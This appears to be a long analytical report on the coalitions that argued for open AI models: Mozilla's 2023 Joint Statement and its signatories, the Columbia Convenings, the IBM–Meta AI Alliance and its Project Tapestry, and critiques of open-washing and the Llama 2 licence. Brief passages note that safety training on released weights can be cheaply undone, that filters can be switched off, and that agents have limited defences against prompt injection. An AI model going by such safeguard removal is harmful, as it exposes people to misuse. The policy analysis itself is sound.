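| Mozilla, including its fellows and venture fund | 8 | Mark Surman, Mitchell Baker, Abeba Birhane |
| Meta | 2 | Yann LeCun, Joelle Pineau |
| Mistral AI | 3 | Arthur Mensch, Cedric O |
| Other companies | 17 | Hugging Face, Flower Labs, Fiddler AI |
| Investors | 4 | AI Fund, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) |
| Universities and research institutes | 19 | Princeton, Stanford, INRIA |
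| Rights and policy groups | 7 | AI Now, Access Now, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Non-profit bodies for open software, data or models | 9 | EleutherAI, Linux Foundation, Creative Commons |
| Serving ministers | 2 | Jean-Noël Barrot (France), Audrey Tang (Taiwan) |
| Journalists, former officials and others | 8 | Maria Ressa, Felix Reda |
| None given | 3 | |

Some of these assignments are judgement calls. Jenia Jitsev, for example, is listed with both LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, and a German research centre, and counts here as a researcher. Moving a few such names would not change the proportions much. Companies and investors, excluding Mozilla, make up 26 of the 82, a little under a third. Universities, rights groups and non-profit open-source bodies make up 35.

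More of the signatories had ties to Mozilla than the printed affiliations show. Deborah Raji appears under the University of California, Berkeley, but Mozilla's participant list for a meeting four months later also calls her a Mozilla fellow. Victor Storchan, listed without an affiliation, was by then leading research at Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company. Surman and his co-author also linked to a profile of Pelonomi Moiloa, who signed for the start-up Lelapa AI, as an example of a Mozilla "founder".

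The displayed list has no signatories under OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, the companies that sold access to closed models, or under IBM, which launched the AI Alliance with Meta five weeks later. Most of the companies that do appear either published open-weight models, as Meta and Mistral did, or built products and services around other people's models. These affiliations clearly lend some support to the charge that openness served such companies' interests.

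But the list also contains people who had spent years criticising large technology companies, including Meta. Amba Kak signed for AI Now the day after her institute joined the complaint to Sunak. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Maria Ressa, the Nobel laureate who founded the Philippine news site Rappler, had long accused Facebook of spreading the disinformation used against her. These critics signed alongside LeCun and Pineau, but it is implausible that they did so to protect Meta's market. Their organisations study or report on AI systems from the outside, and need access to those systems. Surman and his co-author praised signatories for working "alongside people they usually disagree with".

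Barrot, one of the two serving ministers who signed, was a member of the French government, which was resisting strict rules for foundation models in the negotiations over the AI Act. Mistral, then France's best-known AI start-up, had three signatories, including the former French digital minister Cedric O. Barrot's signature therefore fits his government's industrial policy as well as the letter's argument about safety.

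Sources differ on how many people signed the letter. Surman and his co-author wrote on 7 November that they had signed along with "over 1,500 others". The AI Alliance later cited "over 1,200" signatories. Mozilla gave over 1,800 in May 2024, and the letter's page shows 1,821, which is the current total. If the list kept growing after publication, the Alliance's number is probably a count from the first days, copied without checking the page again.

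### Regulation, open markets and open source

Mozilla did not want AI left unregulated, though the Joint Statement is easy to read as a plea for that. Surman set out Mozilla's own policy twice in the week after the statement.

*A Third Way on AI* presents well-designed regulation, open markets and open source as three levers that belong together. Surman and his co-author praised much of the executive order but regretted that the United States still had no comprehensive privacy law. They criticised the summit for relying on companies to regulate themselves, which they said "isn't really governance at all", and for its interest in licensing language models. They argued against licensing by quoting Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's view that it would increase concentration. Narayanan had signed the Joint Statement.

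They wanted governments to enforce existing competition law and to set rules for dominant firms in advance, as a British bill then proposed. They pointed out that Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and that Google had bought DeepMind years before. Open source was meant to give smaller firms access to the basic technology, but they conceded that it "isn't a panacea" and that companies can use it to consolidate their power, a more guarded position than the "antidote" of the week before. The measures depend on one another, because free models do little for a start-up that a dominant company can buy or squeeze out, and competition alone does not protect a person whom an AI system treats unfairly. Mozilla also had a commercial stake, since Mozilla.ai was listed among the organisations developing open models.

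The Senate submission, dated 8 November, goes further. Surman wrote it for the privacy and liability session of the AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held to prepare legislation. He told the senators that regulation was needed "sooner rather than later", and that small companies and open-source developers should not escape oversight or binding rules. He asked for a federal privacy law, more public money for technologies that protect personal data, and liability shared among everyone who helps build an AI product.

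Surman gave the example of a company that fine-tunes a leading laboratory's model as a mental-health chatbot and finds that it gives harmful advice. He argued that no single party is always to blame. A model's biases and its tendency to invent facts usually come from its original training, and the laboratory is better placed to correct them. Other faults arise from the particular use, which the company running the chatbot knows more about. He concluded that senators should be sceptical of claims that the law should regulate AI only at the point of use.

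Surman wanted some duties to fall on the developers of models, including open ones, which put him at odds with people on his own side. LeCun had said a week earlier that governments should regulate products but not research and development, and IBM's Christina Montgomery had asked Congress to regulate uses. Frontier-model regulation also starts with duties on developers, but Surman disagreed with its advocates over licences and did not base the duties on a model's capabilities. He wrote that requiring every project to meet "minimum criteria of responsible release" was different from effectively banning open source.

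He did not list the criteria or explain what should happen to an open model that fails them. If the developer may not publish it, the criteria work much like the release standards in Anderljung's paper; otherwise they are advice. He proposed proportionate liability, with lighter demands on a small non-profit than on a large company that releases open models "as part of its broader business strategy". He warned that many companies were using talk of openness as a facade, and that not everything labelled "open" was open. He named no company, but Meta was the largest one releasing models in this way.

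Mozilla made the same demand in simpler words on a petition page. It welcomed the executive order and the summit as a promising start and asked supporters to help turn them into "more binding rules".

### The first Columbia Convening, February 2024

Mozilla and Columbia held two meetings after the letter, called the Columbia Convenings. On 29 February 2024 they gathered over 40 people to work out what "open" should mean for AI. LeCun attended, as did Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, and Anthony Annunziata, who ran IBM's part of the AI Alliance.

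The meeting produced a policy paper and a technical framework. Udbhav Tiwari (2024), Mozilla's head of global product policy, wrote up the recommendations for lawmakers in *Policy Readout*. He asked for legally required risk assessments of certain AI applications before wide deployment, with regulators able to review them and enforce compliance. He also asked for independent audits under a common standard, voluntary at first and binding later, and for liability rules that separate the duties of those who build a model from the duties of those who deploy it. A table in the paper lists the benefits and drawbacks of opening each part of an AI system, and the drawbacks for model weights are malicious alteration and unauthorised use. Mozilla drew on the meeting's findings in its advice to the Commerce Department that spring. Mozilla (2024) announced the advice along with a joint letter urging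 caution about regulating the publication of open models.

The risk assessments cover applications, although Surman had warned in November against regulating only at that level. One person's write-up of a meeting with over 40 guests is weak evidence that Mozilla had changed its mind, but it does suggest that the group found it easier to agree on duties for particular uses than on duties for models.

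Basdevant and colleagues published the framework in May. They divided a model into datasets, code and weights, and then divided each of these into smaller parts. The datasets, for instance, include the main training text, fine-tuning examples, human preferences used to shape the model's answers, and test material. The framework also covers the hardware and software the model runs on, the product people use, and the documentation, licences and safeguards for all of these. A developer can open or close each item separately.

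The framework replaces the vague word "open" with a long list of questions, which makes it harder to pass off a partly open model as fully open. By design, it does not set how many items must be open for a model to count as open. It was unlikely to settle that question, since its 16 authors included both LeCun and Maffulli. The Open Source Initiative published its own definition in October 2024.

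Its appendix on open disputes contains the most candid passage in the coalition's work on safety. Basdevant and colleagues list among these disputes how to deal with people who remove a model's guardrails once its weights are public. They say safety researchers have proved that current methods of training a model to behave well are "worthless" for protecting released weights, because a malicious user can undo the training very cheaply. They present this as part of a debate in which others hold that no single set of values should go into every model and that the right safeguards depend on the harm in question. They nevertheless concede the main factual point made by Seger's group, and the Joint Statement contained no similar concession.

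### The second Convening, November 2024

The second meeting took place in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, the day before government AI safety institutes from several countries met there. This time the subject was safety. Twelve people spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper, and over 45 people attended the meeting. The French government co-sponsored it because it was an official event leading up to France's AI Action Summit in Paris the following February, and the French minister for AI gave the closing remarks. The guest list in Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* is broader than the list of names displayed under the letter. It includes a responsible-AI lead from Google DeepMind, an adviser to the US AI Safety Institute and David Krueger, a Montreal academic known for his concern about existential risk.

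In June 2025, François and colleagues published the proceedings, which contain a research agenda, a survey of tools that developers can use to make open models safer, and a survey of content filters with a plan for improving them. A content filter is a separate program, often a small model itself, that checks users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks any that break a rule. Companies that sell access to closed models usually build filters in. A developer who downloads an open model has to find, test and connect them, and the existing tools often duplicate one another or do not work together. François and colleagues took this point partly from the AI Alliance. Participants at the meeting also complained that filters and their test data were too centred on Western countries and served other languages badly.

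The proceedings also cover AI agents, systems that take actions such as booking travel or changing computer code. Participants worked through examples of an agent choosing a babysitter and an agent booking a holiday. Filters that judge one text at a time work poorly for agents, because a series of actions may do damage even when each one looks harmless. François and colleagues found only limited defences against attacks that use such a series, or against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads.

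They concluded that openness "can enhance safety" by allowing independent scrutiny, letting many groups develop safeguards and bringing in more cultures. This claim is weaker than the one in the Joint Statement, whose signatories had written that public access makes technology safer. The letter opens by conceding two dangers, and the agenda addresses one much better than the other. Better filters, tests and documentation help ill-equipped developers who want a safe product, but they do little against malicious users, who can run the same weights with the filters switched off.

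## The AI Alliance and its programme

IBM and Meta announced the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023, five weeks after the Joint Statement. They recruited organisations, whereas Mozilla had collected signatures from individuals. The Alliance named 57 founding members, including IBM and Meta, and promised projects, working groups and a governing board.

### The founding members

The launch list divides by kind as follows.

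| Kind | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 25 | IBM, Meta, AMD, Intel, Oracle, Sony, Hugging Face, Stability AI |
| Universities and their institutes | 20 | Yale, ETH Zurich, University of Tokyo, IIT Bombay |
| Non-profit organisations | 7 | Linux Foundation, MLCommons, Cleveland Clinic |
| Public agencies and intergovernmental research bodies | 5 | NASA, the US National Science Foundation, CERN |

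The first figure is slightly too high as a count of separate businesses, because IBM owns Red Hat and Travis Oliphant ran both Quansight and OpenTeams. Even so, companies made up 44% of the founders, compared with a little under a third of the names Mozilla displayed under its letter. The bigger difference is that no digital rights group was a founding member of the Alliance, while Mozilla's list included people from AI Now, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Mozilla was not a founding member either. The founding member closest to a digital rights group was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies, including IBM and Facebook, had set up in 2016.

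Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (2023) repeats the Alliance's claim to represent $80 billion in research and development, 400,000 students and 100,000 staff. The $80 billion must be the members' total research budgets added together, not money pledged to the Alliance, since Meta and Intel alone spent about $53 billion on research and development in 2022.

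### Who stayed away

On launch day, Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, listed companies that were absent from the alliance, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business (Constellation Research, *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance*, 2023). ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* also noted the absence of those two companies. Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research laboratory, complained that public discussion had centred on "a very small number of institutions". He answered "You know who" when Weiss asked which ones, and did not name them (*IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, 2023).

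Weiss reported that the large closed developers had cited competition and safety as their reasons for keeping models private. Those reasons did not rule out joining the Alliance, which did not require members to publish models. Many founders, such as Dell and the Cleveland Clinic, were not known for making any. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the shared tools would help "whether models are shared openly or not". Google or Microsoft could have joined, but they would have lent their names to a group that the press was describing as a challenge to them.

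Nvidia's absence needs another explanation, because it sells chips to both open and closed developers. It may have stayed out because one of the Alliance's objectives was to improve the software that lets AI models run on a wider range of chips. Nvidia's lead rested partly on most AI software running best on its own hardware, and three of its competitors, AMD, Intel and Cerebras, were founding members. This is an inference from the companies' interests, as Nvidia gave no reason at the time.

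Some makers of open models were also missing from the Alliance. *Champion for Openness*, an article from Andrew Ng's teaching company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the Alliance but noted that EleutherAI and Mistral AI, the developers of GPT-Neo and Mistral, had not joined, although their licences were more permissive than Meta's. Both had people on Mozilla's list. The article also noted that the Alliance had not clearly defined "open". The founders counted Llama 2 among the open models their members had created, so any strict definition would have excluded the best-known model from Meta, one of the two companies leading the Alliance.

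### Six objectives

The Alliance planned to start or expand projects with these aims:

1. Develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and tools for responsible AI, including a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools.
2. Advance open foundation models, including multilingual models and models for scientific work.
3. Encourage a wider choice of AI chips by improving the software they depend on.
4. Support training in AI skills and academic research.
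5. Produce educational material to inform the public and policymakers about AI's benefits and risks, and about "precision regulation".
6. Launch initiatives and hold events that encourage safe open development.

Members were to form working groups on these topics, with a governing board and a technical oversight committee to set project standards. Anthony Annunziata of IBM said this would happen in the coming months, according to TechRepublic's *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation*. Gil told Weiss that governance details were still unsettled and might lead to an external non-profit.

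Thurai doubted that the programme added much. Developers could already measure speed with MLPerf, language skills with GLUE and fairness with AI Fairness 360, he said, and he was "not sure what the alliance is offering at this point". His case is stronger than he made it, because MLPerf comes from a founding member, MLCommons, and IBM itself created AI Fairness 360. A catalogue might still help developers decide which of many overlapping tools to trust, but that is a modest service for an organisation whose members include NASA and CERN.

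### The argument for building in the open

The founders' case has four strands, which the launch announcement and its several dozen member statements mix together.

The first is a shared technical base. Members maintained much of the software that AI developers already relied on, such as PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training models. When one laboratory improves such a tool, every other user benefits and nobody has to repeat the work. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai called open source "the backbone of all leading artificial intelligence software". That is a fair description, and closed developers use these tools as well. But the 2023 debate was about publishing the weights of powerful models, and nobody had proposed to restrict PyTorch. The success of shared tools makes sharing weights look attractive, but it does not show that sharing them is equally harmless.

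The Alliance's founders also wrote that more collaboration would help developers identify and reduce risks before releasing a product. Mozilla's signatories had made a different claim, that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Developers can share information before release even if they keep their weights private, and the Frontier Model Forum existed partly for that purpose. The Alliance made a stronger argument, about how much publication adds to risk, in its comments to the US government the following year.

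Competition was the plainest motive. Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley said that open innovation "levels the playing field", and CJ Desai of the software company ServiceNow saw "no room for a winner-take-all approach". By August 2026 the AI Alliance was comparing closed, metered AI to the walled-off online services of the early 1990s, which the open protocols of the internet replaced. The comparison leaves out cost. Any programmer can implement an open protocol, but somebody has to spend a great deal of money on each new generation of large models. Open models can therefore make competition more equal only while developers are willing to pay for them and give them away.

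The fourth strand concerned the law, and it came from IBM.

### Precision regulation

Precision regulation is IBM's name for application-level regulation. Christina Montgomery recommended it to the Senate in May 2023, asking for rules on deploying AI in specific cases, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would assess the impact of high-risk uses, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system.

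Suppose a garden centre and a recruitment agency both download Llama 2. The garden centre uses it to answer questions about opening hours and roses, and the agency uses it to rank job applicants. Under precision regulation, the garden centre might only have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. The agency would have to assess whether its rankings disadvantage women or older applicants, and perhaps explain a rejection. Meta, which trained the model, would have few or no obligations for either use.

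Frontier-model regulation would have the opposite effect in the same case. Llama 2 fell far below the proposed compute threshold, so neither Meta nor the two firms would have any duties, however unfair the rankings were. If Meta trained a model above the threshold, it would have to report on it and perhaps test it before release, even if every later use were as low-risk as selling roses.

Each approach therefore misses harms that the other can address. A threshold on computation does nothing about a weak model that discriminates in hiring. Rules on uses do little about criminals, as Markus Anderljung and his co-authors had objected. A legislature can enact both kinds of rule, so precision regulation is a case against frontier rules only if the burden of duties on developers outweighs the harm they prevent.

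The phrase "precision regulation" appears once in the Alliance's objectives, which do not define it. It comes at the end of the fifth objective, in a list of what the Alliance would inform policymakers about: "benefits, risks, solutions and precision regulation for AI". The first three items are general subjects, but the fourth is one company's preferred policy. DeepLearning.AI's article summarised this objective as a plan to "educate and lobby" policymakers.

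The 57 members had probably not all adopted IBM's view. NASA and the National Science Foundation belonged to a government whose president had just ordered developers to report on models above a compute threshold. In his launch statement, the foundation's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, wrote about sharing the Alliance's tools with researchers and did not mention regulation. For an agency or university, joining was mostly a commitment to collaborate on research.

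### A coalition with dues and boards

Gil had left the Alliance's organisation vague. Eighteen months later, in June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025), by then with more than 180 members, announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits. One, a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, would run research, education and open-source projects, and can lobby only to a limited extent. The other, a trade association under section 501(c)(6), can lobby freely and would handle advocacy, industry standards and policy.

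Annunziata and a representative of Meta were to co-chair both boards. The other seats went to people from member organisations, including MLCommons, ServiceNow and Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of the web for research and AI training. A separate steering committee, with representatives of 20 members, would advise on strategy. The boards control money, contracts and legal matters and generally leave decisions about individual projects to others. Late in 2026, a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page said that the charity's application for tax-exempt status was still pending.

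Members of the trade association who pay more have more influence over its policy. Platinum members, the top tier, get a seat on the policy steering committee, and Gold members vote for the committee. Silver members and start-ups get neither a seat nor a vote. The AI Alliance told prospective members in 2026 that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open-source models. It planned to spend the dues on a public campaign, briefings for Congress and federal agencies, and a new policy framework modelled on the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. The 1997 framework had urged governments to let the private sector lead.

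Signatories of the Joint Statement endorsed only one short text, while members of the AI Alliance belong to a body that continues to take positions. The Alliance opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and sent requests to the Trump administration in 2025. By April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Blog* (2026) was urging lawmakers to rethink New York's RAISE Act, another law aimed at frontier developers. An Alliance comment is evidence of what its policy group wanted, but not of what members such as CERN or Yale believe. The Joint Statement's signatories clearly agreed with its text, but the text takes no position on any particular law.

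### What the Alliance built before 2026

The Alliance's technical work looks more like a collection of members' projects than the output of a single laboratory. In *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to a briefing in July 2026, Stony Brook University, a member, counted more than 30 open projects among 205 organisations in 29 countries.

The AI Alliance lists models such as SemiKong, a language model tuned for the semiconductor industry. The start-up Aitomatic is one of its main developers. The best-known data tool on the list is Docling, which turns PDFs and other documents into text that AI systems can use. IBM Research is its main developer. Members also started the Open Trusted Data Initiative, which aims to help companies document their training data well enough to comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act.

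Two of the evaluation projects closely match the first objective. In October 2025 the Alliance presented GEO-Bench-2, a benchmark for AI models that work with geographical data such as satellite images. In April 2026 it presented CUBE, a method of packaging tests for AI agents so that developers need to adapt each test only once. CUBE partly answers Thurai's point that there were already plenty of benchmarks, since it is meant to make them easier to use together.

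It is hard to say how much of this the Alliance caused. IBM had its own reasons to publish Docling, and Aitomatic led SemiKong. The Alliance gives members publicity, a place to find partners and, for some projects, computing power and legal help, so it may have helped projects reach more users. Its headline figures cover members, projects and contributors, but not how many people use the results.

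### Project Tapestry

On 8 April 2026 the AI Alliance (2026) announced Project Tapestry, a platform on which organisations in different countries would train one large open model together. Yann LeCun joined as Chief Science Advisor. He had left Meta and now chaired AMI Labs, a start-up he had co-founded.

In arguing for Tapestry, LeCun criticizes the kind of openness he defended at Meta. Open-weight models are everywhere, he says on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, but a few companies still choose the data and the design. "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." In 2023 the Alliance had presented Llama 2 as one of its members' achievements. Under Tapestry, governments, universities and companies would contribute to the model itself, then build and fully own their own versions, which the Alliance calls sovereign derivatives.

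Many potential partners hold data that they cannot hand over, such as medical records or government archives. Tapestry's answer is federated training, in which the data stays where it is and the model's weights travel. The simplest form, called federated averaging, works like this:

1. A central server sends the current weights, θ, to every site.
2. Each site k trains its copy on its own data for H steps, which produces slightly different weights, θₖ.
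3. The sites send their weights back, and the server averages them, giving more influence to sites with more data: θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ/n) θₖ, where nₖ is the number of examples at site k and n is the total.
4. The server sends out θ_new, and the cycle repeats.

If each site takes only one step (H = 1) over all its data, θₖ = θ − η∇Lₖ(θ), where Lₖ is the average error on that site's data. The weighted average of the results is θ − η∇L(θ), exactly the step that one computer would take with all the data. With a larger H, the match is only approximate. Each copy drifts towards weights that suit its own site, and if the copies drift far apart, their average may not suit any site.

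Frequent merging avoids the drift but takes time. Sending the 140 gigabytes of Llama 2's largest version over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes, so distant sites cannot merge after every step. The Alliance says published research has shown that distributed training can match ordinary training. It considers distributed training across institutions with different owners, laws and hardware to be new.

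Keeping data on site does not make it fully private, as researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the updates a site sends out. The AI Alliance's technical documentation for Tapestry, also titled *Project Tapestry*, assigns this problem to a working group. Its list of possible defences includes secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined update, and differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has a noticeable effect.

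### What Tapestry has delivered

Thirty people met in Paris in May 2026 to plan Project Tapestry. At the meeting, LeCun called federated training "one possible mechanism", according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, so the method was still open to discussion. In June, BharatGen, an Indian AI developer linked to IIT Bombay, agreed to lead India's part. The AI Alliance (2026) reported that Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the company FPT were involved.

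The first results came on 1 September, under the name Milestone Zero. Sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models in two trials by exchanging only weights. The Alliance published three technical findings:

- Halving the number of merges, with the same total amount of training, made the result about a third worse.
- The Indian site had more computing power and a faster network than the Australian one. It finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates.
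- When a site lost its connection, the others went on training with the latest update they had.

The drift problem therefore occurs at this scale, and the second finding is just as awkward for the project. If the better-equipped site hardly learns from the other, the Indian model is close to what India could have trained alone. Tapestry depends on rich and poor partners gaining from each other, and most of the countries it aims to attract have much less hardware than the leading companies.

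The trials also tested cultural adaptation, the main purpose of the sovereign derivatives. Further training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. The Alliance reported this under the heading "What didn't work" and made cultural adaptation one of three topics for the next round of tests, planned for September to November 2026.

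These trials tested a method, and Tapestry had not yet produced a base model. The partners planned to finish a small one by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 or later, if they could find enough computing power, data and money. Across all its work, the Alliance was seeking more than $100 million and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing, the work of 10,000 graphics processors for a year. That equals 87.6 million processor-hours, about fifty times what Meta used for the largest Llama 2. This is only a target, though it would be a large amount for a public project. The page's stated goal is a model "more performant than any other". The project was still far from that, and the main lesson of its two trials was that the sites need to merge more often.

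The listed consortium members are BharatGen, Monash University, Flower Labs, Aitomatic and Stony Brook University, with three more organisations joining for the second round. Neither IBM nor Meta is listed.

### Whether Meta is still a member

Meta's role in the Alliance has become unclear. When the Alliance incorporated in June 2025, it named Annunziata as IBM's co-chair but referred only to "a representative from Meta". Ten months later, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" beside Meta on both boards. By August 2026 the page no longer listed a seat for Meta. Annunziata had become chairman of the charity, and LeCun sat on its board, though as chairman of AMI Labs.

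Some evidence suggests that Meta is still involved. The trade association still listed Meta as a member in July 2026, and the AI Alliance kept Clegg's launch statement on its home page more than a year after he had left Meta. The membership list is better evidence than the old quotation, which proves very little. Neither Meta nor the Alliance appears to have publicly explained the empty seats.

IBM's position also changed. In November 2026 Annunziata was missing from the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page, and no names were listed under the heading for the trade association's board. The website may only have been partway through an update, because IBM was still active. On 5 November the Alliance's blog carried a design for Indian AI infrastructure that IBM had published with BharatGen and another company, NxtGen. Meta had been absent from the boards for much longer, and it is not listed in Tapestry's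 consortium either. It was probably still formally a member, but it had no visible part in running the organisation it had co-founded.

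## The charge that openness served company interests

Meta and IBM stood to gain from open AI, and critics had pointed this out before either coalition existed. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) made the charge in most detail in *Open (For Business)*, arguing that large companies were using the language of openness to strengthen their position and win lighter regulation. David Widder was a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, Meredith Whittaker was president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Sarah Myers West worked at the AI Now Institute. They examined what openness in AI lets outsiders do and who profits from it, and took no position on whether it is good or bad in general. They published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*.

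### What an open model leaves closed

Outsiders need little more than an ordinary computer to read published software code, change it and run the result. A large AI model depends on computing power, data and human labour as well as code, and a developer can publish the weights without sharing any of these.

Widder and colleagues stressed the cost of the computing power needed to run a model for many users as well as to train it. They cited a financial firm's estimate that Microsoft would need $4 billion of infrastructure to put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine. A start-up that downloaded Llama 2 avoided paying OpenAI's prices but usually had to rent servers from one of a few large companies. Most developers also trained their models with CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming framework, which works only on Nvidia's chips.

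Even freely available data can be a barrier, because preparing it takes work. The research project BigScience combined 498 datasets to train its open model BLOOM, and its members filtered out spam and other noise partly by hand. Meta released neither the text used to train Llama 2 nor the more than one million new examples that people had written or rated for the chat version. Widder and colleagues drew attention to this kind of labour. They observed that companies say little about such work, much of it badly paid and some of it harmful to the workers, and that hardly anyone criticises this silence as a lack of openness.

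Outsiders can therefore adapt a finished model, but the company that trained it has already made the decisions that shape it most. The paper calls fine-tuned products "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". Yann LeCun made much the same complaint in 2026 while promoting Project Tapestry, after he had left Meta.

The argument is strong against the claim that free weights level the playing field, which the paper attributes to Mozilla's announcement of Mozilla.ai, among others. It is weaker against the rest of Mozilla's case, because the Joint Statement also asked for independent research and public accountability, and Widder and colleagues agreed that the most open systems make some kinds of auditing possible. Also, not every firm wants to train a model from scratch. A garden centre that needs a chatbot may be content to depend on a larger company's model.

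### How a company gains by giving a model away

The paper compares Meta to earlier companies that funded free software to weaken a rival or secure a platform. IBM put $1 billion into the Linux operating system around the turn of the century, largely to reduce Microsoft's control of the market. Google released its Android phone system as open source and attracted programmers, whose apps then attracted customers. Publishing the code did not stop Google from dominating the market, and the European Commission later fined it €4.34 billion for using Android to restrict competition.

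Meta's toolkit PyTorch shows how a company gains from setting a standard. Most academic AI researchers used it. In 2023, three of its four lead contributors worked for Meta, and the fourth had worked there before. If a university team builds a new kind of model in PyTorch, Meta's engineers can add it to their own products with little extra work. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that year that the toolkit had "generally been very valuable for us" for this reason.

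Meta also gained outside labour. After the first LLaMA leaked, volunteers soon worked out how to run it on a laptop. Meta could study and use such improvements because its own systems had the same design. A Google employee, in a memo that leaked that spring, accurately described Meta's gain as "an entire planet's worth of free labor". But the volunteers had chosen the work and received a model worth millions of dollars, and Google could read their published improvements too.

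Giving a model away also hurts competitors who sell one. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion piece from late 2026, points out that Meta earns its money from advertising, so free weights cost it little and undercut companies that charge for access. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Nvidia has a similar interest, because everyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it.

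Widder and colleagues thought the companies' political gain from openness mattered too. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google, the head of Microsoft's GitHub and a software trade group that included IBM warned that the law would harm open-source development. The computer scientist Zeerak Talat replied that exempting open models could hurt small firms. If the company that trains a model has no duties, the firm that adapts it bears the whole burden. A recruitment agency that uses Llama 2 to rank applicants, for example, would have to answer for faults that Meta was better placed to fix.

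### The terms of the Llama 2 licence

Critics could find evidence for the charge in a document that Meta wrote itself. Three terms of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* bear on it:

- **Size.** A company had to request a separate licence if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users. Meta could refuse "in its sole discretion".
- **Outputs.** Nobody could use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, apart from Llama 2's own derivatives.
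- **Uses.** An attached policy prohibited a long list of activities, including weapons development, malware, illegal drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure.

The size clause counts users only in the calendar month before Llama 2's release. A start-up that grew past 700 million users later would not need permission, so Meta had in effect excluded a short list of companies that were already that large, such as Google and ByteDance. In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, published on release day, Robison (2023) described the terms as a way to freeze out competitors.

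The clause on outputs affected users far smaller than Google. For example, a university that used Llama 2 to write answers to chemistry questions could fine-tune Llama 2 on them, but was not allowed to use them to improve EleutherAI's Pythia, a much more open model. Work that started with Llama 2 therefore tended to stay in Meta's family of models. OpenAI had a similar rule against training competing models on ChatGPT's output, so Meta applied a closed developer's restriction to a model it called open source.

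Under the Llama 2 license, people owned the modifications they made to the model, so Meta could not demand a company's private version and benefited only from work that people chose to publish. But anyone who sued Meta for copyright infringement over Llama 2 would lose the right to use it. Several authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over the first LLaMA that same month.

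The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* gives two reasons for rejecting Meta's description of LLaMa as open source. The Initiative's long-standing definition for software forbids licences from discriminating against persons or groups, which Meta's size clause does, and from ruling out fields of activity, which its use policy does. The Initiative added that researching controlled substances or running infrastructure might benefit society, and that even requiring users to obey the law causes problems where laws conflict or are unjust. It did not object to Meta's wish to restrict competitors, only to calling the result open source.

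Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's director, said in The Register's *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) that he was happy to see Meta widening access to powerful AI. His signing the Joint Statement three months later beside two Meta employees was consistent with that view, since he agreed with them about access even though he disagreed about the name "open source".

The name matters because of open-washing, calling a model open while withholding what openness would require. Many companies besides Meta have done this. The blog Codex Americana (2026) describes a 2024 survey in which Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse graded more than forty supposedly open language models on fourteen aspects of openness and found many to be "open weight at best".

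This complaint conflicts with the safety case against open models, which calls for tighter control of misuse. If Meta had satisfied the Initiative in 2023, Llama 2 would have had no contractual ban on using it to make weapons or malware. Such a ban is hard to enforce, but dropping it would still have loosened Meta's control over misuse.

Meta later relaxed one term in its *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, from July 2024. It kept the size clause but dropped the ban on using outputs, asking instead that models improved with Llama carry the Llama name. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* overlooks this change when it says that all the earlier restrictions remained. The Initiative was right that the licence still failed its rules and that Meta had added an exclusion for users in the European Union, though this covered only the Llama models that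 process images as well as text.

### Two definitions, two models

When the AI Alliance launched, reporters asked what it meant by "open". Sriram Raghavan of IBM told Lazzaro that the Alliance had no view yet and would set up a working group to form one. He expected the group to describe several levels of openness. Lazzaro wondered whether Meta was trying to change the ideals of open source because it could not meet them.

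Fifteen months later there was still no formal definition. In a comment on the Trump administration's plans for AI, the AI Alliance (2025) said it would be premature to adopt one. It used "open" for models whose weights are publicly available "under a permissive license that allows for research and commercial use".

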